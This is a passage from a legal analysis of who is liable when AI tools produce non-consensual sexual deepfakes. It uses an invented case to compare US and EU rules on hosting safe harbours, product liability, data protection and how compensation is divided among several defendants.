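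Henderson also worried that a company might keep better legal protection by doing less about safety, because the more it shapes its model's answers, the more they look like its own content. A design-defect claim creates the opposite incentive, because a jury can hold missing safeguards against the company. Which incentive is stronger depends on how far Section 230 covers generative tools.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

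A company might also argue that the model produced the harmful output autonomously, without anyone at the company or the app choosing it. In California, AB 316 has barred that defense since 1 January 2026 for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system.

The law covers everyone in the chain, so in the variant of the invented case, neither A nor B's operator nor C could blame the model's unpredictability. The law creates no new claim, so the woman would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. It also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A could still tell the jury that B's operator disguised the request, or that C would have found another app.

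AB 316 may not apply to the Tennessee teenagers' case. The perpetrator made the images of them in 2025, before the law took effect at the start of 2026, and California courts usually presume that a new law does not apply to earlier events. The plaintiffs could respond that a rule about what a defendant may argue at trial applies to any trial held after the law took effect. They would also need the judge to apply California law.

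Even where it applies, AB 316 may change little in cases like these. When people used Grok to undress women in images, Musk blamed the users rather than claiming that the model had acted alone. AB 316 still allows defendants to blame users.

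## When a platform or generative tool counts as a neutral host

AB 316 stops a company from blaming its model for harm, but since 1996 American law has often protected online services from liability for material their users supply. European law gives them a more limited form of this protection. In the invented case, Platform D is the clearest candidate for it. Whether A or B also qualifies depends mostly on whether a tool that alters a photograph is processing its user's material or creating new material.

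The law usually protects hosts because they receive too many uploads to check. If D receives five million uploads a day and a person needs ten seconds to look at each one, D would need about 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If D were liable for every unlawful upload, it would delete anything doubtful. Legislators therefore exempted hosts from liability unless they learn of an unlawful item, usually from a report, and fail to remove it promptly. The delay harms the victim, who has to find the image herself while other people can still see it.

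### Article 6 and Section 230

In the EU, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online services, covers services that store information provided by a user at that user's request. Such a service is not liable for illegal content as long as it does not actually know about it and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove the content or block access to it "expeditiously". Other articles require hosts to let people report content, and forbid governments from making them monitor everything their users post.

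Legislators copied Article 6 almost unchanged from Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, so rulings on the older text still matter. Article 6 protects a neutral host only from liability, so a court can still order the host to end an infringement or prevent another one.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after someone has told the service about an unlawful post. If the woman sent D a link to the image and D did nothing, D would lose its safe harbour in Europe but keep its Section 230 protection in the United States. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal crimes, intellectual property claims and, since 2018, some claims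 about sex trafficking.

### Altering a picture under Section 230

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provides. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so a service can be protected as the host of one item on a page but not for another that it helped create or develop.

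The leading case on this line is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the same federal appeals court as *Lemmon*. Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match them. Housing groups alleged that this was unlawful discrimination. The court held that the site had no protection for those answers because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly illegal about them. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where users could write whatever they liked.

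One example in the court's opinion fits image editors well. An operator keeps its protection if it corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork, because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel. B does much the same to the woman's photograph, which was lawful until B's model added the sexual content. A's portrait edit had nothing to do with the illegality. An upscaler that sharpened the fake nude afterwards would have a better claim to protection than B, since the picture was already unlawful.

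B's operator would reply that B is a neutral tool and that the idea came from C. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar argument in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs alleged that the fraudsters used Meta's generative tools to produce text and images for the ads. The judge held that Meta would not have come up with the language without the fraudsters, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

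On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230 because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' advertisements. The two rulings clearly distinguish making content from distributing it. However, *Bouck* is weak authority because the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case as barred by federal securities law. The Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI may provide a firmer test, as Miller (2026) suggested in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

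*Bouck* also touches on a question *Taamneh* left open, whether a company knows about something that only its software has processed. Meta argued that its review was automated, so no person had looked at the advertisements. The judge called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to automate the review. Goldman, a law professor who often defends Section 230, complains that the judge settled a hard question about machine knowledge in a few lines. The complaint is fair, but the opposite answer would let a company avoid knowledge by having no one look.

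The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230 can extend to generative AI platforms. It cites *Taamneh*, where the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive and indifferent to content. The comparison does not help much with image generators, because the algorithms in *Taamneh* passed on material that users had already made. The Court also did not decide *Taamneh* under Section 230.

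### Storing an upload and making a picture in EU law

European lawyers reach a similar result through the definition of hosting. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary* concludes that Article 6 does not apply directly to generated output, because users neither provide it nor ask the service to store it. Leerssen's *Embedded GenAI on Social Media* (2024) calls the output of services like ChatGPT and Midjourney "quite clearly ineligible" for the safe harbour.

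A generative service can still be a host for other things it stores. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT hosts what its users type in and the custom versions of the chatbot that they build. By the same logic, B may be protected as the host of C's original photograph, which harmed nobody, but not as the maker of the image that caused the harm.

Leerssen finds the answer less clear when a social network builds an image generator into its own posting screen. The network's model makes the picture, but it goes online only if the user decides to post it, and Leerssen thinks the safe harbour could still apply in many such cases. That is plausible for a claim about publishing the image but less convincing for a claim about making it, because the model has already made the sexual image when the user decides to post it. Grok's operator would have more trouble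 than most in relying on the safe harbour, since Grok itself posted many of the edited pictures.

### When a European host stops being neutral

A service that stores other people's material can lose its protection by taking an active role in presenting or promoting it. The EU's Court of Justice developed this idea in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), after the cosmetics company complained that sellers on eBay were infringing its trade marks. The Court held that eBay did not become active merely by storing listings, setting the terms of its service and charging for it. It would become active if it helped sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them, because that would give it knowledge of the listings or control over them. Even a neutral host would lose its protection if a diligent business in its place would have realised that an offer was unlawful.

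Ten years later, in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court dealt with pirated recordings and books on YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded. It held that a host loses its protection only through knowledge of, or control over, specific content, and not through a general awareness that some users upload illegal material. YouTube did not gain specific knowledge by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search box or recommending videos based on a viewer's profile. Many platforms took this to mean that a recommendation feed was compatible with neutrality, but two later rulings have made that much less safe to assume.

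### *Russmedia* and data protection

In August 2018 somebody placed an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a further appeal reached the Court of Justice.

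Russmedia had done what the bargain asks of a host, but the Court ruled against it on 2 December 2025 under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. The Court held that Russmedia and the person who placed the advertisement were joint controllers of the personal data in it. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, modify and pass on users' advertisements for its own purposes. Russmedia also decided how advertisements appeared and allowed people to place them anonymously.

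Information about a person's sex life is among the data that the GDPR protects most strongly, and the Court held that this is so even if the information is false. It concluded that a marketplace operator must:

- identify advertisements containing such data before publishing them;
- check whether the advertiser is the person shown;
- refuse to publish if not, unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies;
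- take technical measures against other sites copying these advertisements.

An operator cannot avoid these duties by invoking the safe harbour, because the e-Commerce Directive cannot interfere with the GDPR.

Woods thinks the reasoning could extend to intimate images posted without consent, and points out that many services have similar terms, allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising. If the reasoning covered D, D would have had to check C's post before anybody saw it. The woman could then claim compensation even though the image was fake, and even if D had removed it minutes after her first message.

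Critics think the ruling goes much too far. In Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), Michael FitzGerald quotes Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, who wrote that the Court may have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA". Keller worries that claimants can restate almost any complaint about a post, including defamation, as a complaint about personal data. FitzGerald prefers the narrower answer that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave in his non-binding opinion before the ruling. Szpunar would have treated Russmedia as a controller of its advertisers' account data but only as a processor, acting on the advertisers' behalf, of the personal data in their advertisements. The Court rejected this without much explanation.

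The Court also asserted, again without really explaining why, that these checks do not amount to general monitoring. A site can hardly find the few sensitive posts without scanning all of them. *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* (Cisse and O'Connell, 2026) asks whether a social network would have to confirm that both partners had agreed to a post celebrating their engagement, since the post reveals something about their sexual orientation.

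The judgment can also be read more narrowly. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as "landmark" GDPR judgment* stresses how much weight the Court gave to the facts: very sensitive data, severe harm, broad terms of use and advertisers whom nobody could identify. It also notes that the GDPR allows a company to take account of cost and of what is technically possible. The narrower reading seems more workable, because a marketplace could verify advertisers in its adult section at modest cost, whereas D would have to run every holiday photograph through a consent check. But the judgment is not clearly limited to marketplaces, and a national court that wants to help a deepfake victim could rely on its broader language.

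### Algorithmic control and the June 2026 ruling

The other ruling changed the test for neutrality. Coyote System, a French company, sells a driving aid that passes on its users' reports of roadside checks. France can prohibit such companies from relaying information about certain checks, such as those for drink-driving, and Coyote argued that the prohibition forced it to monitor its users. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-188/24* (2026) that a provider that uses an algorithm to determine "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" it shows information controls that information, and so loses the exemption.

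Either knowledge or control is enough for a provider to lose its protection, so it can lose it over a post that none of its staff has seen. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that, under the ruling, an algorithm that only categorises and indexes posts to make them easier to find does not amount to control. To amount to control, the algorithm has to determine what people see in the interest of the provider or its service. Coyote's software combined reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones and generated traffic information from the rest, and the judges left the French court to decide whether that was control.

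Lawyers disagree about how much of the safe harbour is left. Linklaters, in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, warns that any automatic recommendation or moderation system might now end the protection. Matheson, in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, points out that the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overturning it, and thinks that basic recommendations remain compatible with neutrality. D would struggle to rely on Matheson's reading if its feed ranks posts to keep people watching advertisements, because such ranking is hard to describe as indexing.

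The digital-rights group EFF argues that control should mean control over the content itself, and fears that platforms will now remove lawful posts to protect themselves. It also regrets that the judges left out a distinction drawn by Szpunar, who advised the Court in this case too. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Joined Cases C-188/24* (2025), he argued that Coyote was not a host because its algorithm transformed users' data into "a new information layer". That test would have separated B, which turns a photograph into a new picture, from D, whose feed only changes who sees it. The Court's broader test may disqualify both as hosts.

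Matheson also describes a later ruling, *AGCOM v. Google Ireland*, about gambling videos on YouTube. Google had reviewed the main theme and most popular videos of certain channels before agreeing to share advertising revenue with their owners. The Court held that this review gave Google knowledge of the channels' essential content. The same reasoning might apply to an app store that reviews B before listing it and takes a share of its sales.

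Even if D lost the safe harbour, the woman would still have to show that D broke a duty under national law and that this caused her loss. If D removed the image an hour after C posted it, a court might well find that D had acted reasonably. She would have a much better case if D's algorithm had pushed the image to thousands of people who had not searched for it.

### Recommendations in American law

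In the United States, one federal appeals court has treated a platform's recommendations as the platform's own expression. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's personalised For You page had shown her a video of it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court in Philadelphia allowed part of her mother's case to continue. It reasoned that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because it covers only other people's information. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision of the same year that treated platforms' curation as expression under the First Amendment. They suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

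Other federal appeals courts protect recommendations. One is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and whose earlier decisions Judge Seeborg followed in *Suddeth*. The woman's claim over D's feed could therefore survive in Pennsylvania and fail in California. Even in Pennsylvania, she would have to show that D broke a duty under state law. The disagreement matters less to B, because B made the picture.

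### Duties to remove images and cut off services

Congress has reduced the importance of Section 230 for intimate images without rewriting it. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, including a deepfake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. This duty applies mainly to public forums for user-generated content and to sites that regularly publish intimate images. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and the woman cannot sue D for damages under it. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

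This gives American victims something close to the European arrangement, with a fixed deadline that the DSA lacks. But even if D complies fully, C can use B to make a new picture, which is not an identical copy and so needs a new request. The Act also gives platforms little reason to reject false requests.

California's AB 621, in force since the start of 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly help others create or spread sexual deepfakes. The law presumes that a company is knowingly helping if it supplies something that keeps a deepfake pornography service running, such as hosting or payment processing, and continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. This notice concerns the whole service instead of a single picture. For this kind of harm, California's rule is the opposite of the one in *Cox*, where continuing to serve known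 infringers was not enough for liability.

The law works best on embedded use, where A would have 30 days to close B's account after the woman or a prosecutor sent the evidence. It does little in successive use, or against a developer whose weights B's operator has already downloaded, although the company that rents servers to B can stop renting them. That company might argue that Section 230 overrides the state law because it merely stores B's website, an argument A could hardly make about pictures its own model had made.

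### Who is responsible for what a model produces

Several courts have considered the argument that the user, not the company, is the author of a model's output. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and ran the models, and the simple prompts had not determined what the output said.

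A deepfake victim could use that reasoning against B, though it does not fit perfectly. The lyrics came from OpenAI's training data, whereas C uploaded the woman's face and asked for exactly what B delivered. B's operator supplied the rest of the picture and the ability to combine it with her face.

The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion on a narrower point in the same month. Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI but proved that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures bearing Getty's watermarks, which infringed its trade marks. Stability AI blamed users' prompts, but the judge disagreed because the company controlled the model's training data.

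The Munich court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, since the model could reproduce them, but the London court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's photographs. This disagreement matters to sites that host model files. If a file trained on one woman's pictures can itself be unlawful, the site may have to delete it on request, but if only the pictures it produces are unlawful, the site has a better argument for leaving it online.

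A Chinese case dealt with such a site, an image platform where users could train and share LoRA add-ons. Somebody had trained one on Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to Feng, the platform's base model could not produce a specific image of Ultraman from his name alone, but with the add-on it did so consistently. The Hangzhou courts held the platform liable and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. The appeal court reasoned that offering users this training justified a higher standard of care, so the platform could be liable even if the rightsholder had never complained. Anyone could reuse the file, which multiplied the infringements. An add-on trained on a real woman's face raises the same concerns, with much worse consequences for her.

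The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) avoids the question of who authors an image made with Grok. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, asked the court to ban Grok from undressing people in images without their consent. xAI replied that the user makes the picture and uses Grok as a tool. The court treated xAI as an intermediary that controls Grok's functions, and therefore as the right party to stop the images, whether or not it is liable for them. It banned the practice for people living in the Netherlands, with a penalty for noncompliance of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

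Offlimits had strong evidence. On 9 March it had used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, three days after the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could produce such material. An order like this suits victims who mainly want a service to stop, but it does not compensate anyone the service has already harmed.

### A German proposal to treat generative tools like hosts

Feng proposes a middle way under German tort law, in which generative tools would not get the DSA's safe harbour, but courts would borrow its central idea and make liability depend mainly on knowledge. The Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2013, in a case where Google's autocomplete had linked a businessman's name to fraud and Scientology. The court treated the suggested search terms as Google's own content, but held that Google normally has to act only after it learns of a violation.

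Under the proposal, a company that offers a generative system to the public would have to act on notices from injured people and filter out the reported output and anything substantially similar. It would have to look for violations on its own initiative only if its service carried a heightened risk, as the Hangzhou platform did. Only human knowledge of a violation would count, because Feng doubts that software can judge whether an image is unlawful. The company would also be treated as knowing when the illegality was obvious enough that somebody should have noticed. Its voluntary safety checks would not count against it.

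Companies that supply models to other businesses, or publish the weights, would in principle have much lighter duties. They would not have to filter output or act on a victim's complaint. Feng reasons that the business customer decides what the model is for and can better foresee the risks, and that the supplier and customer can divide the cost by contract. A supplier that also ran a public service on the same model would owe the full duties for that service.

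Feng's approach has advantages when a tool makes an unpredictable mistake. Feng criticises a ruling by the regional court in Kiel, which held the operator of an automated business-information site directly liable for false statements about a company, whether or not it knew of them. A chatbot's provider is in a similar position when the chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone. The provider could not have listed that falsehood in advance, but a notice identifies exactly what to block.

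Notice works badly for undressing apps. A host can remove a post by deleting it, but a generator can make another image in seconds. If B has made pictures of 10,000 women, a notice from each can only prevent further pictures of her, not the first picture of the next woman. Feng would probably answer that B is a high-risk service and must check proactively, which is a good answer for B but doesn't cover A in the variant. It is hard to see why A should be free to ignore a letter from the woman when it could close B's account. A clause in A's contract may move money between A and B's operator, but the woman is not a party to it, and B's operator may have no money.

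Feng also wrote before the Munich ruling and before the EU banned systems that lack adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes. A provider in the EU can no longer wait for a complaint before acting against those images, and a German court would have little reason to set a lower standard for damages.

In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo suggest another exchange. They admit that generative services do not fit the DSA's categories, but would give them its protection from liability in return for taking on its duties to assess and reduce risk. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Bassini and Palumbo note that the Commission may currently be able to act under the DSA against X for integrating Grok, but not against Grok itself. Their proposal would close this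 gap and spare small firms from strict liability for output they cannot fully predict. But requests to undress a woman in a photograph are predictable, so the case for protecting providers until somebody complains is much weaker for those images than for a chatbot's false statements.

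## The case for compensating the victim in full and dividing the cost afterwards

Under every approach described so far, the woman in the invented case has to work out which company did what before anyone pays her. She starts with only the picture, and the Tennessee suit shows how hard it can be to learn whose model made one. The companies may not know much more, since according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single actor in an AI supply chain fully understands how the system works.

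Supporters of shared liability think the victim should not have to divide the cost among the companies. Under joint and several liability, she could collect her whole loss from any company legally responsible for her injury. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, and she bears whatever she cannot collect.

The main argument for joint and several liability is that the victim has one indivisible injury. A court that puts 10% of the fault on A is judging how careless A was compared with the others, not finding that A caused a tenth of her humiliation. The percentages are also hard to prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, gives the example of a chain in which one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, others fine-tune and deploy it, and a user then causes harm. Under joint and several liability, the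 companies can argue about their contributions after the victim has her money.

### A loss of 100, divided in different ways

The figures in this example are invented. In the variant, where B's app runs on A's model, the woman's loss is €100,000, made up of €20,000 for therapy and lost pay and €80,000 for distress. A court puts 60% of the fault on C, whom nobody can find, 30% on B's operator, and 10% on A, whose filters had an obvious gap.

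Under joint and several liability she recovers the full 100, from B's operator, from A or partly from each. Under several liability she recovers 40, with 30 from B's operator and 10 from A, and bears the remaining 60 herself.

When the victim recovers in full, B's operator and A still have to divide C's 60 between them. The usual American method is to divide it in proportion to their own shares, three to one. B's operator takes on 45 and A takes on 15, bringing their totals to 75 and 25. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a case in which the court used the same method after some defendants turned out to be insolvent, raising shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

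California has had a mixed rule since voters approved it in 1986. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost pay, but only severally liable for non-economic loss, such as distress. The woman would recover all 20 of her economic loss and 32 of the other 80 (40%), for a total of 52.

| Rule | B's operator pays | A pays | The woman recovers | She recovers if B's operator has no money |
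|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, with C's share divided by fault | 75 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| California's mixed rule | 39 | 13 | 52 | 28 |
| Several only | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The Californian rule is particularly hard on people harmed by fake media, because distress is usually most of their loss. Someone with the same total loss, but with 80 of it in medical bills and lost wages, would recover 88. California's courts have softened the rule in some cases. The state's Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that people who injure someone intentionally cannot use it to pay less because others were negligent, which might apply to the operator of an undressing app. An appeal court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997) that the rule does not protect the companies in a product's supply chain when a defect alone caused the injury, but A would reply that C's conduct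 was also a cause.

Many other states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, most often 50% or 51%. In this example only C passes it, so the woman would recover 40. Such a threshold works badly when the person most at fault is also the hardest to find.

Several liability also makes her compensation depend on where a jury puts each point of fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. About a third of them put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that software cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of those answers, depending on the measure, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company running the system.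 If ten points moved from B's operator to C in the invented case, the woman would lose 10 under several liability and nothing under joint and several liability.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen joint and several liability for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original text. Article 21 of the directive keeps the old law in force for earlier products.

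Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 adds that this applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The same recital excludes information, including the content of media files. The app that made the fake picture can therefore be a defective product, but the picture itself is not one. Under Article 5 any injured person can claim, even if, like the woman, they never used the app.

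Article 8 makes several kinds of business liable:

- the manufacturer of the defective product, which here is B's operator;
- the manufacturer of a defective component that the product's maker integrated, if the component made the product defective;
- a substantial modifier, who counts as a manufacturer, as already explained;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative, or failing those the company that warehouses and ships the product.

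The first two cover B's operator and A in the variant. A has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the fault lies in B's design or in instructions that B's operator gave A. This is close to the American component-parts rule, and A's defence is again strongest if B's operator had bypassed the model's refusals.

If both companies are liable, Article 12(1) lets the woman claim the whole sum from either, and under Article 14 the one that pays can pursue the other according to national law. Under Article 13(1), a company's liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. Neither company can therefore deduct C's 60% from what it owes the woman, even though C, as a private user, is not liable under the directive.

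In the original version, where C carries the portrait from one tool to the other, the directive gives the victim a claim only against B's operator, because A's editor did nothing unsafe and is not a component of B. Joint and several liability determines how much each liable party may have to pay, but it doesn't make anyone else liable.

An anonymous or foreign operator is still a problem. If the woman cannot identify a liable business in the EU, Article 8(3) lets her ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. Article 8(4) extends this to online marketplaces, but only where an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. An app store that clearly shows the developer's name would probably fall outside this rule. An undressing website that sells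 directly to users may have no importer or distributor in the EU at all.

### Proving the defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. B's operator could argue that its app is not defective because it did what its designers intended. It might add that C's request was not a reasonably foreseeable use, since recital 46 refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

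The woman's better argument relies on the EU's ban on undressing apps. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. B breaks the ban, and so does an image model offered as a service without adequate safeguards, if the model counts as an AI system. Whether a ban in the AI Act is a "product safety requirement" is untested, because the directive has not yet applied to any case.

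The directive also makes her claim easier to prove. Once she has shown that it is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under Recital 42, this includes documents the defendant has to compile specially. If B's operator refuses to hand over its records, the court presumes that the app was defective. Under Article 10(4), if the case is too technically complex for her to prove in the ordinary way, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

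These rules work only against someone she has already sued. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the directive would not make platform D reveal what it knows about the image's origin. She does have time to look, because under Article 16 the three-year limit for suing starts only when she knows, or should know, who is liable.

### Open models outside commercial activity

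Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, putting such software on a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. If a company then builds the software into a product it sells, under recital 15 the company, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software.

This is fair to a student who shares a small image model, but it leaves the woman with only one defendant, the operator of an undressing app, who is quite likely to disappear.

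Some developers of open-weight models will not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under Article 4(7), supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity, so a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may be liable. The wording of the licence could matter too, because Recital 14 describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software. A developer whose licence forbids sexual images of real people might therefore lose the exemption, while one whose licence permits every use keeps it. That would be perverse, and a court could avoid it by focusing on whether the developer acted commercially. The directive also does not mention model weights, so a developer could argue that a file of weights is information and not software.

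### Which injuries count

For harmful media, the directive's biggest limit is the short list of damage in Article 6. The list covers personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under recital 21, this damage must be medically certified and affect the victim's general state of health in a way that could call for treatment. An invasion of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself under recital 24. Damage to reputation is not on the list either.

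Suppose B's app makes fake nudes of two colleagues. One develops post-traumatic stress disorder, certified by a psychiatrist, and can claim for therapy, lost pay and, if national law allows it, her suffering. The other is humiliated and stops going to work events, but has no diagnosis. She gets nothing under the directive, although the app and the kind of picture were the same. The directive is similarly harsh on victims of voice cloning. Parents who send €10,000 to a fraudster imitating their daughter get nothing unless they become ill, because their loss is only financial. The same is true of a teacher who loses a job over a fake recording.

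Even for the colleague with a diagnosis, compensation will depend on where she lives. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, predicts that awards for pain and suffering will continue to vary between countries. In the worked example, 80 of the 100 is for pain and suffering. The survey also found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which their courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

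### Full liability under data protection law

The directive does not affect claims under the GDPR, which cover much of what it excludes. Article 82 gives a right to compensation for non-material damage, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the damage does not have to reach any particular level of seriousness. The colleague without a diagnosis could therefore claim if she proved some actual damage.

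Article 82(4) of the GDPR also imposes a form of joint and several liability. If several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing of personal data and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, which is a heavier burden than most defendants bear.

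In the variant, B's app sends the woman's photograph to A's servers, which send back a fake nude. That looks like one processing operation involving both companies. If A is only a processor, it is liable only if it broke a processor's own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A would say that it followed the instructions of B's operator, and the woman would answer that an instruction to undress her was not lawful.

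In the original version, A is almost certainly not liable for the fake nude. The Court of Justice held in *Fashion ID* (2019) that a joint controller is not responsible for earlier or later operations whose purposes and means it does not determine, and A had no say in what C did with the portrait.

Damages may be modest. The woman in *Russmedia* won €7,000 at first instance. A victim with a diagnosed injury would do better to bring both claims, although she could not collect twice for the same loss.

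### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

Other claims, including an ordinary claim that A was careless, depend on national law, and the claimant usually has to prove fault and causation without the directive's help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

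The proposal would have applied to whatever kinds of loss national law recognises, so in many countries it would have covered invasions of privacy. But it would have given deepfake victims only limited help. Undressing apps and portrait editors are not usually high-risk systems, so the disclosure rule would not usually have covered them, and the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The woman would still have had to prove that the company was at fault. The proposal also left the division of liability among several wrongdoers to national law, so it would not have guaranteed her the full 100.

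The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought agreement among governments unlikely (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). Two months later the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against suing over the withdrawal (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). In a Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act does not provide compensation for victims, so it is a poor answer to this complaint.

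Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla, published after the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, says a replacement would have to decide whether liability depends on fault, how the companies in the chain share it, and how claimants get evidence that only the companies have. As a baseline, the report proposes that everyone whose fault a claimant can demonstrate should share responsibility, with easier access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. It would keep stricter rules, such as product liability, for some cases. The evidence rules matter as much to the woman as the sharing rule, because joint and several liability does not help her if she cannot prove that at least one solvent company was at fault.

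### Licences and indemnities

A will usually have a contract with B's operator, and that contract can change who finally bears the cost. The most common way is through an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other side for certain losses. Suppose A's licence requires B's operator to indemnify A for any claim that arises from the app, and the woman collects 100 from A. A could recover 75 without the indemnity, but can recover all 100 with it.

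A cap on liability can also work in A's favour. Suppose the licence limits A's liability to B's operator to 5. The woman collects 100 from B's operator. The operator would normally recover 25 from A, but now it recovers only 5 and bears the other 95.

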